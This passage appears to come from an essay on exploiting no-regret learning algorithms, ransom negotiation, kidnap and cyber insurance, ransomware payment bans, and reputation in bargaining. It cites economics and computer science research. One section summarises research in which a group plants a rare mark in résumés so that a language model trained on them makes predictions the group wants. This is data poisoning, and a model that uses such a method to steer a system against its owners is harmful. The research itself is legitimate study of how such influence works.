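| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
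| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | None | 900 |

In the first 500 rounds, Left is the learner's best reply and the optimizer gains nothing, while the total the learner would have earned by always playing Mid falls by 1 each round. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose, and after 50 rounds its total has fallen to the same level as Right's. From then on, Mid would earn the learner 1 a round, but its total is still hundreds of points below zero. The learner therefore plays Right, which gives the optimizer 2 a round, and the series ends just as Mid's total gets back to zero.

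The optimizer has earned 0.9 a round, and this approaches 1 as the bonus shrinks and the series lengthens. A multiplicative-weights learner with a step size of 0.1 changes its choices more gradually, so the optimizer would earn a total of about 730 against it instead of 900.

The learner has zero regret because it earned 50 points from Left in the first half and lost them after the switch, for a total of zero, the same as the best fixed choice would have earned. However, it would have earned 450 points more by playing Mid in the last 450 rounds.

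The trick works on any mean-based algorithm, such as multiplicative weights or EXP3. In a series of T rounds, an algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays a choice with probability at most γ whenever that choice would have earned over γT points less so far than another choice. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as T grows. With 10,000 rounds and γ at 0.01, for example, the algorithm plays any choice that is over 100 points behind with probability at most 1%.

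In trade, this pattern resembles an introductory offer. A supplier that is cheap for a year makes shopping around seem pointless, and can then raise its prices and keep them high until the customer's bad experiences outweigh the good year. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, cite a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that shows how much a buyer can lose by bidding with a mean-based algorithm in repeated auctions where it is the only buyer. The seller can collect nearly the whole value of the trades, which is more than it could get from a buyer who thinks strategically.

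### Learners that prevent the extra gain

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dividing a fixed sum meets this condition, but most bargaining doesn't, because both sides lose when talks fail. The same limit holds if the learner has only two choices, as the fish wholesaler does, but it isn't guaranteed for a wholesaler choosing among 20 prices.

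A learner with more choices can protect itself by using a stricter standard, called *swap regret*. For each choice, the learner checks whether another choice would have earned more over the rounds in which it made that choice. In the example, playing Mid in every round where the learner played Right would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is zero. Deng and colleagues show that if a learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the optimizer can't do better than its Stackelberg value in the long run.

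In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove that if an algorithm can be left with a swap regret of R, there is some game in which an optimizer earns a total of R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. They design that game around the algorithm's weakness, so the result doesn't mean that an optimizer could exploit the algorithm in every negotiation.

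Algorithms with low swap regret learn more slowly. With N choices, the standard guarantee on total regret is larger by a factor of about √N, so the learner needs about N times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. A wholesaler choosing among 20 prices would need about 20 times as many sales. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also warns that the optimizer's advantage can take a very long time to disappear.

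Private information makes protection harder still. If the learner is a buyer with a hidden limit that changes from deal to deal, Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible limit is not enough. Roughly, their solution is to apply the swap test to complete plans, each of which gives one response for every possible limit. With 10 possible responses and five possible limits, there are 100,000 plans to track, and they suspect that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Negotiations with several moves also require a stronger standard than swap regret. A learner can therefore protect itself with little computation only in the simplest games, while most haggling involves both hidden limits and several moves.

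### Computing the best plan

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on the differences between the running totals of its choices. Deng and colleagues therefore describe the optimizer's problem as steering a point across a map, where each region is the set of totals for which the learner makes a particular choice. In the example, the optimizer first steers deep into Left's region and then spends as long as it can in Right's. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best route in general.

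Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, find the optimizer's best plan against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The plan is to repeat one strategy, which a computer can find quickly. The optimizer gains little from knowing the algorithm, at most ln(m)/η in total above the ordinary value of the game, where m is the learner's number of choices and η is its step size. With 20 choices and a step size of 0.05, the gain is no more than 60 points, even over 10,000 rounds.

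Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, in general games, no efficient method can always find a plan against multiplicative weights whose payoff per round is within a small constant of the best plan's. The result holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. To prove it, they translate the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of cities, into a game in which a near-optimal plan would give a near-shortest tour. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) extends the result to a wider class of mean-based learners.

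This result gives a learner little protection. The proof relies on the difficulty of getting within about 0.2% of the shortest tour, so it rules out efficiently finding near-perfect plans but not very profitable ones. It also concerns games with many choices, and efficient methods exist when each side has only two. The plan above that earned 900 points only required counting to 500.

### An optimizer with less information

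So far, the optimizer has known the learner's payoffs. Suppose instead that the restaurant doesn't know whether a crate costs the wholesaler $20 or $65. If a crate costs $20, refusing $80 eventually brings the price down to $60. If it costs $65, the wholesaler would lose money by selling for $60, so the restaurant would never get any fish by holding out for that price and should accept $80.

The restaurant can tell the two apart if it knows how quickly the software learns, because a wholesaler with the lower cost would soon start asking $60. If it knows only that the software has no regret, it can't be sure when to give up. The definition restricts only the long run, so an algorithm could ask $80 on the first thousand mornings and still have no regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves that in some games the optimizer can't overcome this kind of uncertainty. Whatever method it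 uses, there is a no-regret learner that, with one of two possible sets of payoffs, keeps it a fixed amount per round below its Stackelberg value.

The same paper shows that an optimizer that knows enough about how the learner updates its choices can spend a small share of the rounds testing the learner's reactions, use them to estimate the learner's payoffs, and then commit to a strategy with a safety margin. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that receives advice about the learner's algorithm instead of working it out.

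According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), an optimizer can also need exponentially many rounds to get close to the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner that forgets old data slowly. The paper also cites proofs that the optimizer may never get that close if the learner is noisy or plans ahead.

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that the guarantee weakens when a player faces two learners at once. For example, a buyer might have two suppliers who must each choose between standards A and B for parts that fit together. Each supplier earns 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. The buyer gains 1 if both choose B and nothing if both choose A. If the suppliers' algorithms start on A, neither supplier ever has a reason to switch, so the buyer gets nothing even though its Stackelberg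 value is 1.

That example is a little unfair to the optimizer, because the buyer has no choices to make and its Stackelberg value assumes that the suppliers settle on the standard it likes. In D'Andrea's other example, even the most pessimistic version of the Stackelberg value is 0, but the two learners fall into a three-round cycle in which the optimizer loses a third of a point per round. The optimizer can still secure a value lower than the Stackelberg value, one that allows for any coordination between learners that satisfies a stricter no-regret condition.

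### Teaching at a loss

Economists who study learning call the optimizer's tactic *strategic teaching*. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) gives an example that can be read as two firms choosing how much to produce. If both produce a moderate amount, each earns 13. If the teacher produces a large amount while the learner stays moderate, the teacher earns 9 and the learner 6. The learner then does better by cutting back, which gives the teacher 15 and the learner 7.

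The teacher gives up 4 in every round before the learner cuts back, and gains 2 in every round after that. If the learner takes 10 rounds to respond, the teacher needs another 20 rounds to break even. A patient player would therefore rather be the teacher. The learner's earnings fall from 13 to 7.

Learning well isn't enough to protect the learner. Schipper considers *uncoupled* rules, which use a player's own payoffs and the other side's moves but not the other side's payoffs. A learner using such a rule can't distinguish the teacher from a firm whose best choice really is always to produce a large amount. If the learner gives way to that firm, as it should, it must also give way to the teacher. Schipper proves that if an uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every finite game, a player whose opponent uses it would do better to teach than to use the rule too.

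The same confusion helps a stubborn buyer. A restaurant that refuses to pay $80 in order to bring the price down looks like one that values the crate at only $70. In bargaining models, a player who never concedes is called a *commitment type*, and a flexible player may gain by pretending to be one.

People steer computer opponents in experiments. An earlier version of the article, Schipper (2015), describes an experiment by Duersch and colleagues in which people competed with a computer program that always gave its best reply to their previous move. The price was 109 minus the total number of units produced, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each side produces 36 units and earns 1,296. A person who always produces 54 units gets the Stackelberg profit of 1,458. One subject earned more than that by repeating a cycle of four quantities.

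A cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units shows how this is possible:

- Producing 108 units pushes the price to zero and loses 108, but the program replies by producing nothing.
- The person then sells 70 units with no competition and earns 2,660.
- The program returns with 19 units and then 27, while the person produces 54 and 42 and earns 1,890 and 1,638.

The average is 1,520 a round. This program was unusually easy to steer because it stored only one move, so one round of losses was enough to clear the market.

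Teaching can also benefit both sides. Schipper mentions experiments by Hyndman and colleagues in which people used teaching to help their opponents reach an equilibrium, in games where the teacher had nothing to gain by leading them to a different outcome.

### Who can be the optimizer

With all these tactics, a player takes an early loss and recovers it in later rounds. A ransomware victim who holds out only to teach the crew a lesson takes the loss but gets none of the later benefit, like a one-time buyer who refuses a price. Schipper quotes the economists Fudenberg and Levine, who observe that most learning theory assumes nobody has much reason to influence an opponent's future play. They justify this assumption for large, anonymous populations, and it also fits a crew's victims well.

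Returning often may not be enough if the learner has a long memory. Suppose the wholesaler's records already contain 5,000 crates that other customers would have bought at either price. Asking $80 would have earned $20 more on each than asking the lower price, a lead of $100,000, and each refusal by the restaurant reduces that lead by $40. The restaurant would have to refuse 2,500 times. At one refusal each morning, that would take almost seven years and cost the restaurant $25,000. If the software counted only the last 100 offers, 34 refusals would change its price, at a cost of $340.

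A long memory is therefore a good defence against a buyer who refuses, but the optimizer exploits it in the game with Top and Bottom. A wholesaler that gives less weight to old sales would notice sooner when a generous customer turned tough, but would also give in sooner to a stubborn one.

A recovery company or an insurer could play the optimizer against a ransomware gang, but the client whose ransom demand it refused would bear the loss, and later clients would benefit. A gang could also play the optimizer. If an insurer let a mean-based algorithm choose its offers, a gang that attacked many of its clients could settle cheaply until quick, generous offers had the best record, and then start refusing them. The insurer could limit the damage by judging each kind of offer on its results in recent cases instead of its average over all cases.

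## Ransom insurers and payment bans: victims acting together

When an insurer refuses to pay a ransom so that the gang will demand less from the insurer's later clients, the current client has good reason to object. The conflict is sharpest in kidnapping, where the client may lose a relative or a colleague. Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, has studied how insurers deal with this conflict, and in *Held to ransom* (2019) she asks how an employer can look after a kidnapped employee without encouraging armed groups in the region to kidnap more.

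### Kidnap insurance at Lloyd's

About 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London dominate the world market for kidnap insurance and share information with one another, Shortland writes in an article for SIOE, a society of researchers who study institutions. They cover the ransom and supply consultants who guide the negotiation, according to The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance*. A family that has never spoken to a kidnapper can therefore draw on the experience of firms that have seen many cases.

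Each insurer would like the others to pay low ransoms. Shortland's article *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* argues that unusually large profits for kidnappers set off kidnapping booms and undermine the insurance market. But an insurer can gain by paying too much. Suppose it can end a kidnapping two months sooner by paying $150,000 instead of $50,000, and the earlier release is worth $120,000 to the insurer and its client. Paying more leaves them $20,000 better off on this kidnapping. News of the payment adds $2,000 to each of the next 100 ransoms, which costs the market $200,000. An insurer with 5% of the market bears $10,000 of that, so it still comes out $10,000 ahead, while its competitors lose $190,000. In this example, only an insurer with more than a tenth of the market would lose by overpaying.

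A single insurer covering the whole market would bear the full cost of overpaying a ransom and would refuse to do it. Lloyd's has kept its competing firms, which it calls syndicates, and deters them from overpaying. Boing Boing's *How Lloyds of London solved the precarious market for kidnapping ransoms* (2016) quotes Shortland's explanation that the Lloyd's corporation can exclude any syndicate that departs from the agreed procedure and imposes costs on the rest. Exclusion is a serious threat because outsiders lack the information they would need to price the insurance. Victims rarely talk about their experiences, for fear of attracting more criminals.

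Shortland writes that under this system most kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Week puts the chance of coming back alive at roughly 97.5% when professional insurers and negotiators take part, but gives no matching figure for uninsured victims. Shortland (2019), in *Kidnap*, writes that almost all kidnap victims come home safely, so the insurers' contribution to survival may be small. There is a stronger case that they keep victims alive without paying much.

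Insurers can't control what the families or governments of uninsured victims pay, and high ransoms from them make it harder to hold down the next demand, as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out. Shortland's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* describes the same problem in terrorist cases. Government negotiators have no obvious budget limit and often want a quick settlement, and their multimillion-dollar payments reliably lead to new kidnappings. When a government refuses to negotiate, kidnappers often torture or kill its citizens to put pressure on the other negotiations they have under way.

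### What delay did to ransoms in Algiers

Insurers may pay less because they bargain patiently or because their cases are easier, and Shortland's figures can't separate the two. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) uses much older records to measure the effect of patience alone. Pirates from Algiers and other North African ports captured people at sea and along the coasts and sold them into slavery, and their owners often hoped for a ransom. Most Spanish families that raised one gave the money to one of two Catholic religious orders, which sent missions to Algiers to bargain. The orders bargained there repeatedly, on behalf of families who each had a single ransom to pay.

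A notary travelled with each mission and wrote down what it paid. In 1667, for example, a mission ransomed Juan Antonio Sandier, aged 41, after 15 months of captivity. It paid 160 pesos, of which his family or friends had sent 50, and alms from the cathedral in his home town covered the rest. The surviving records of 22 missions between 1575 and 1692 list 4,680 captives.

Over the years, owners could learn roughly what the Spanish would pay for captives of a given kind, but the missions kept secret how much money they had brought for a particular person. They recorded the details of every Spanish captive they could find, partly to hide which ones they wanted. They also had instructions to stall and to feign indifference to the captives they most wanted to rescue.

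Stalling should work because waiting is worse for a buyer who values the captive highly. Missions came about three years apart on average, so a mission that left a captive behind seemed to have little money to ransom that person.

A simple comparison barely shows this effect. Among captives ransomed by the same mission, an extra year in captivity went with a price only about 1% lower. That figure is unreliable in both directions. The Spanish may have waited longer to ransom less valuable captives, which would exaggerate the effect of delay. Owners who overrated a captive would also have held out longer and perhaps still got more in the end, which would hide the effect.

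Ambrus and colleagues therefore used delays caused by slow travel, which had nothing to do with a captive's value. A captive's letter had to reach home, and the money had to come back to one of five Spanish cities where the missions were based or set sail. A messenger covered at most about 13 kilometres a day. Captives whose home towns were twice as far from the nearest of these cities were held two to three months longer. Using only the delay that distance caused, Ambrus and colleagues estimate that each extra year of captivity lowered the ransom by roughly 8%. Being a year older at capture lowered it by only about 1%, so ageing explains little of the drop.

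The estimate depends on distance affecting the price only through delay. In support of this, families in distant towns sent about as much money as families nearby, and the distance from a captive's home to Algiers itself, which an owner could have judged more easily, predicted neither the delay nor the price. The size of the effect is less certain, with a plausible range of 3% to 14% a year among captives for whom the money from home is known.

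Ambrus and colleagues also fitted a model in which the owner names a price at each mission and lowers it after each refusal. The first price is about 65% of what the Spanish would typically pay for such a captive, the third about 50% and the sixth about 40%. In nearly a third of cases, the money hadn't arrived in time for the first mission. Owners couldn't distinguish those captives from ones the Spanish were holding out on for a lower price, so they lowered the price for both. In the model, the Spanish get 54% of the total gain from the ransoms and the owners get 32%. Delay destroys the other 14%.

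Ambrus and colleagues suggest that a central organisation might help today's victims by negotiating for several cargoes at once. However, they also estimate that if owners had sold captives in bundles of 10, the owners' share would have risen to 43% and the Spanish share would have fallen to 47%, because it is easier to guess the average value of ten captives than the value of one.

The same would happen to an insurer that settled ten ransomware cases together. Suppose half of all firms can pay $900,000 and half $700,000, and a crew must name one final price. Its best price is $700,000 per firm, or $7 million from ten. If the insurer had to accept or refuse for all ten at once, the crew could ask for $7.4 million, with about a 99% chance that the firms could pay it between them. An insurer can use what it knows from all its cases, but it should bargain over each one separately.

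Waiting lowered the ransom but kept the captive imprisoned longer. Another year in Algiers would have taken about 13 pesos off Sandier's price. Patience fails against captors who gain from killing. Ambrus and colleagues think their results apply better to Somali pirates, who took $360 million in ransoms between 2005 and 2012, than to ISIS, for which an execution may have propaganda value.

### Why cyber insurers have less control

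Cyber insurers initially did the opposite, paying the first, small ransoms without question because they wanted their clients' businesses running again, Shortland says in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*. A gang that kept records of those cases would have learned that it could safely ask for more.

The insurers had a financial reason to settle quickly. Suppose a policy covers lost business at $100,000 a day, and five more days of talks would bring the ransom down from $600,000 to $400,000. The insurer would spend $500,000 to save $200,000. A kidnap insurer that pays a consultant $3,000 a day could negotiate for two months to get the same reduction and still spend less than it saved. Delay in a kidnapping mostly harms the hostage, while a cyber insurer pays for it directly.

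Whether cyber insurance has raised ransoms overall is unsettled. Shortland, Keatinge and MacColl, in *Insurance as Crime Governance*, report that some people see generous insurance payments as a major cause of ransomware, while many think insurers should help solve the problem. In the Dutch police data, neither having insurance nor using a response firm had a detectable effect on whether victims paid.

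Cyber insurers and response firms also share less than the underwriters at Lloyd's. Each response firm knows its own cases, and Coveware and GuidePoint Security publish averages from theirs. One firm's cases may be too few to describe a gang. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, study groups that pool their members' data to work out how to influence an algorithm, and use a standard formula for the error in such estimates:

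error = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Suppose a firm wants to know how often a gang carries out its threat to double the price, and accepts a 5% chance of being further off. With the 29 negotiations that GuidePoint Security handled in the third quarter of 2026, its estimate could be 23 percentage points too low. With 1,000 negotiations, the error would shrink to 4 points. Most of these firms see several gangs, so the number of cases for each is smaller still.

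Publishing the averages also helps the gangs. A gang that reads that the median payment has risen to $400,000 learns something about what its next victim might pay. Lloyd's underwriters share what they know with each other but keep it from kidnappers, which seems better. Response firms could do the same with a private record of each gang's opening demands and discounts, which deadlines it enforced, and whether its decryption key worked. They should leave out what each client could have paid, because a negotiator like Martino, who sold his clients' limits to the BlackCat gang, could otherwise sell the limits of every client in the record.

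### Laws against paying

A law can bind people who would never join a club like Lloyd's. Italy's 1991 law against kidnapping lets prosecutors freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives, and it forbids insurance against ransoms. Freezing a family's money lowers the most it can pay, so kidnappers have less to gain however desperate the family is. Kidnappings in Italy became rare, but they had peaked in the late 1970s, so the law can explain only part of the decline. Families could also borrow from friends or use money abroad, which they then had to hide from the police.

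Two American states have applied the idea to ransomware. North Carolina's 2021 budget law forbade state agencies and local governments to pay attackers or even communicate with them. The ban on communication also prevents victims who never intend to pay from using talks to gain time to restore their systems, as attackers often extend their deadlines while a victim keeps writing. Florida's ban on payments took effect in July 2022 and covers state agencies, counties and municipalities.

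Neither state offers clear evidence that attackers now avoid its public bodies, and a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a state's public bodies suffer 20 serious attacks a year and a ban prevents a quarter of them. The yearly count varies by four or five through chance, so a researcher would need about six years of records before the ban and six after to be fairly confident that attacks had fallen. Attackers also began reporting and publicising more of their thefts over these years, which would make the comparison harder. Florida's ban did not protect its health department in 2024, when the group RansomHub stole its files and published them after the department didn't pay.

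The British government announced the widest of these bans on 3 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says that the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals and the rest of the public sector, and providers of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Medium and large businesses may still pay but will have to report attacks. The government calls the ban the first of its kind, although North Carolina and Florida already ban payments by public bodies. The British ban is not yet in force. A National Cyber Action Plan, due later in December, will give the details, and Parliament must still pass the National Security Bill that will put them into law.

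The plan is weaker than earlier proposals. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had wanted every victim to report attacks and to get a licence before paying. Under the new plan, smaller organisations need not report. The others must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, but they will disclose a payment only after making it, so officials will have no chance to stop it.

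In theory, a ban gives victims the binding promise that the fish restaurant in the earlier example lacked. Attackers can also learn about a ban faster than they could learn from refusals that victims have stopped paying. If a quarter of councils used to pay, a crew unaware of the law would need about 16 refusals in a row to be 99% sure that something had changed, and every crew would have to learn this separately. If attackers know about the law and believe that councils obey it, victims don't have to teach them through repeated refusals.

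A payment ban makes councils unprofitable to attack only if nearly all of them obey it. If a crew spends $5,000 on each victim and the average ransom is $400,000, it breaks even when one victim in 80 pays. A ban that cut the share of payers from 25% to 5% would reduce the crew's average income per victim from $100,000 to $20,000, still four times its costs. The crew would have a reason to avoid councils only if it had limited time and could attack private companies that pay more often. In that case, the ban would protect councils partly by sending attackers elsewhere.

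To be deterred, attackers must also know whom the ban covers. Martin reports that the government will tell infrastructure providers privately that they are on its list but won't publish the list, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay. Experts have raised a related objection, that most attackers take whatever victims they can get. These objections are strongest for private infrastructure companies, because attackers can recognise a school or a hospital by its name, at the latest when they read the stolen files and decide how much effort to put into the negotiation.

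The most serious objection to a ban is that it sacrifices present victims for future ones. Suppose ten public bodies a year would have paid, and refusing costs each of them an extra £2 million. If an attack costs its victim £4 million, the ban must prevent five attacks a year to break even. Even then, the ban would not help the patients of a hospital that can't restore its records. An exemption for emergencies would help them, but it would also teach gangs to attack hospitals and threaten lives, because those victims could still pay. Kidnappers kill some hostages to frighten other governments, and a gang can similarly publish the data of a victim that is banned from paying to frighten victims that are still allowed to pay.

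A ban can also lead victims to pay in secret. A manager who does so through a consultant won't tell the police which gang attacked or how it behaved, and the gang can then threaten to reveal the illegal payment. The Cabinet Office believes that significant cases in Britain already go unreported, and says that just over 300 businesses reported voluntarily in the past year. The reporting duty for private companies may therefore be more useful than the ban. If the government confidentially gave new victims each gang's record of discounts and broken threats, a firm facing its first ransom note would have some of the knowledge that Lloyd's gives a kidnap victim's family.

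### How large a group must be

Clubs and bans both leave out some victims, but a group may not need everyone. Refusals from one in nine high-limit buyers were enough to lower the price in the earlier pricing example, and a much smaller group can succeed if the learner can recognise its members.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a company that trains an algorithm on people's data to put each person in a category. A group of those people agrees to change its data in the same way. In one strategy, which they call planting a signal, members add a rare mark to their records and switch the category to the one they want. The algorithm then learns to connect the mark with that category. For an algorithm that learns perfectly, the share of all records that the group must supply is at most

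ξΔ / (1 − S + ξΔ)

where S is the success rate the group wants, ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the mark, and Δ is how far the wanted category trails the most likely one in those records. The table takes the hardest case, where Δ is 1, and a success rate of 90%.

| Ordinary records that already carry the mark | Share of all records the group needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
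| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

A rare mark gives the group more influence than a common one, because the group supplies nearly all the algorithm's data on it and does not have to outweigh many ordinary records.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict each person's software and IT skills. The mark was an unusual dash after every twentieth word. When members also changed the listed skill, fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés were enough to control the model's predictions. When they changed only the text, the group needed about 10% of the résumés that already listed the target skill, or 1% to 5% of all résumés. The model then added the skill to its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

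In bargaining, the category is the outcome of the negotiation, so changing it means refusing a deal. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 buyers in the earlier pricing example shop through a cooperative, and the seller sets the cooperative's price from its members' answers. If six of the 50 high-limit members refuse a price of $90, the seller makes $3,960 from the other 44, less than the $4,000 it would make by charging all 100 members $40. At least 556 high-limit buyers would have to refuse to bring the price down for all 10,000.

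A recovery company could do something similar by naming itself in every chat and holding all its clients to the same ceiling. It could also copy the less demanding strategy from the résumé experiment and name itself only when the client didn't intend to pay anyway. A gang's software would then learn to predict refusals wherever the name appeared. The experiment's percentages don't carry over directly, because half a percent of LockBit's 208 leaked cases is one victim, and no sensible learner would change its policy after one refusal. Gauthier and colleagues likewise find that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share, because a larger group can plan from better estimates.

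Victims might instead want the algorithm to ignore something, such as whether they have insurance. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Participants must behave as the algorithm would expect if it didn't know the fact, so insured victims would have to bargain exactly like uninsured ones. More victims must take part when the fact is more informative. For a 90% success rate, about 9% of victims must take part if knowing about the insurance changes the predicted chance of each outcome by half a percentage point on average, and half must take part if it changes the prediction by five points.

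It is hard to get people to join a collective refusal, even when it would benefit the group. In 2019, some drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash started a campaign called #DeclineNow, in which they turned down any order that paid less than $7. They believed the software would offer a refused order to the next driver for about 25 cents more, so the driver who refused lost the job and another driver got the extra money.

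Hardt and colleagues describe the general problem with a simple rule. A person gains by joining only if

success > c / (1 − γ)

where c is the cost of joining and γ is the fraction of the benefit that outsiders get for free. Success is worth at most 1 in this example. If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining pays once the group's success is above 0.4. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, so nobody joins without a subsidy or a penalty. A lower price for every victim is a benefit of this second kind, which is why insurers need the threat of exclusion and governments need a law. A mark helps because outsiders who don't carry it get little of the benefit, at least until they start copying it.

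Several groups acting at once can interfere with each other. In experiments on classifying text and recommending products, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases where a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time alongside another. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how each group can estimate its chances while knowing only part of what the others are doing. If two recovery companies tried to teach a gang different ceilings, the gang might learn neither.

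These results also assume that the learner takes its data as it comes, which LockBit's leaders did not do when they capped discounts.

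## When an opponent's concessions are visible to its other counterparties

If later victims hear that a gang caps its discounts and believe it will keep to the cap, they have less reason to hold out, but each exception they hear about gives them more reason to do so. Economists study this with models of *reputation*, the probability that others assign to a player being a commitment type, which never gives way.

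### Two sides waiting for each other to give in

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies two sides whose demands add up to more than there is to share. Each side is either a commitment type, which never lowers its demand, or flexible. If the sides can make offers frequently, a flexible player does best either to keep its demand or to accept the other side's, because a smaller concession would reveal that it is flexible, and it would then have to give in completely.

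Suppose two companies are dividing $1 million and each demands $700,000. A company that gives in gets $300,000. Delay costs each of them 4% a week, so a flexible company that waits another week loses $12,000 but gains $400,000 if the other side gives in. It therefore breaks even by waiting when the other side has a 3% chance of giving in that week. In equilibrium, flexible companies give in just often enough to keep that chance at 3% for both sides.

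Because only flexible companies ever give in, each week without a concession makes a company look more committed. With a 3% chance of giving in each week, a reputation of 0.2 takes about 54 weeks to reach 1, and a reputation of 0.1 takes about 77. Abreu and Gul prove that both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. If one company's reputation got there first, the other company would give in immediately if it were flexible. The first company would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, so its weekly chance of giving in could not have stayed at 3%.

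The less reputable company makes up the difference at the start, by sometimes giving in at once. When the two sides make equal demands and are equally impatient,

chance of giving in at once = 1 − (lower reputation / higher reputation)

If the two sides have reputations of 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that the weaker side gives in at once is one half. Of 100 companies in the weaker position, ten are committed. If 50 of the flexible ones give in at once, ten of the remaining 50 are committed, so the reputation of those still holding out rises to 0.2, the same as the stronger side's. A flexible company expects $300,000 from the dispute if it is on the weaker side and $500,000 if it is on the stronger side.

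A player loses some of this advantage by making a greedy demand. If the company with the reputation of 0.2 demanded $800,000 instead, its opponent would have only $200,000 to lose by waiting. The company's reputation would then grow by 1.6% a week, while its opponent's would grow by 2.4%. It would become the weaker side despite its better reputation, and would have to give in at once about 7% of the time.

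In a laboratory test by Embrey and colleagues, subjects responded to the possibility of meeting a stubborn opponent, but they demanded more and held out longer than this model predicts.

### One reputation in two disputes

In *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), a central player bargains with two opponents at once. Everyone sees every concession, and the central player is either committed in both disputes or flexible in both. If it gives in to one opponent, the other learns that it is flexible, and the central player has to give in there too.

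Suppose each dispute is over $1 million, with the same demands and cost of delay as before. The central player has a reputation of 0.2, the strong opponent 0.8 and the weak opponent 0.1. The table shows what each can expect if it is flexible.

| Player | Two separate disputes | Concessions visible to all |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent | $600,000 | $488,000 |
| Central player, both disputes together | $800,000 | $600,000 |
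| Weak opponent | $300,000 | $417,000 |

In separate disputes, the central player would give in to the strong opponent at once 75% of the time, and the weak opponent would give in to the central player half the time. When everyone can see the concessions, the weak opponent never gives in at the start, and the central player gives in to both opponents 29% of the time. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's equilibrium works like this:

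- The strong opponent holds out at first, because its reputation is far ahead of the others'.
- The central player could collect $300,000 from each dispute by giving in, so each week of waiting costs it 4% of $600,000, or $24,000. Only the weak opponent might give in meanwhile, which would bring the central player an extra $400,000. The central player is willing to wait only if the chance of this is 6% a week, twice the usual rate.
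- Because the weak opponent gives in at 6% a week, its silence is more convincing. Its reputation would reach 0.8 in about 35 weeks, while the central player's, growing at 3%, would need about 46.
- The two must reach 0.8 together, which is when the strong opponent starts giving in too. The central player therefore needs a reputation of 0.283 at the start, and gets it by giving in at once 29% of the time.

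The strong opponent loses because the central player is now much less likely to give in to it immediately. The weak opponent gains more when the central player has more at stake elsewhere. If the dispute with the strong opponent were over $3 million, the central player would give in at the start 58% of the time, and the weak opponent would expect $532,000. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest this could help explain why small creditors who hold out against an indebted government can get unusually good terms.

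Visible concessions make no difference in this model if the central player's reputation is at least as high as both opponents', or if the two opponents tie for the highest. If the central player has the lowest reputation of the three, its total stays the same, but the strong opponent loses and the weak one gains. The central player loses only when its reputation lies between the other two, and it never gains.

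These results hold even if commitment types are rare. Dividing all three reputations by 100 leaves every figure in the table unchanged, because the payoffs depend on the reputations' relative sizes. Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) had already found, in *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, that an established firm facing several challengers need not prefer that they all see every contest, even when its reputation decides the outcome.

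### Disputes in sequence and half-hidden concessions

A ransomware gang's victims mostly arrive one after another. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's sequential model, the second dispute starts when the first ends. If all three players have a reputation of 0.2, the central player gives in to the first opponent immediately with probability 2/7. That opponent expects $414,000, compared with $300,000 in a single dispute between equals, where neither side gives in at the start. Delay in the first dispute also holds up the second, so, again, waiting costs the central player more and the first opponent's reputation grows faster.

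Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser write that the central player is strictly worse off even when all three start with equal reputations, but their formulas give it $600,000, the same as in two separate disputes. It does lose if it starts with a somewhat better reputation. With a reputation of 0.25, it would expect $760,000 from separate disputes but only $600,000 from the sequence.

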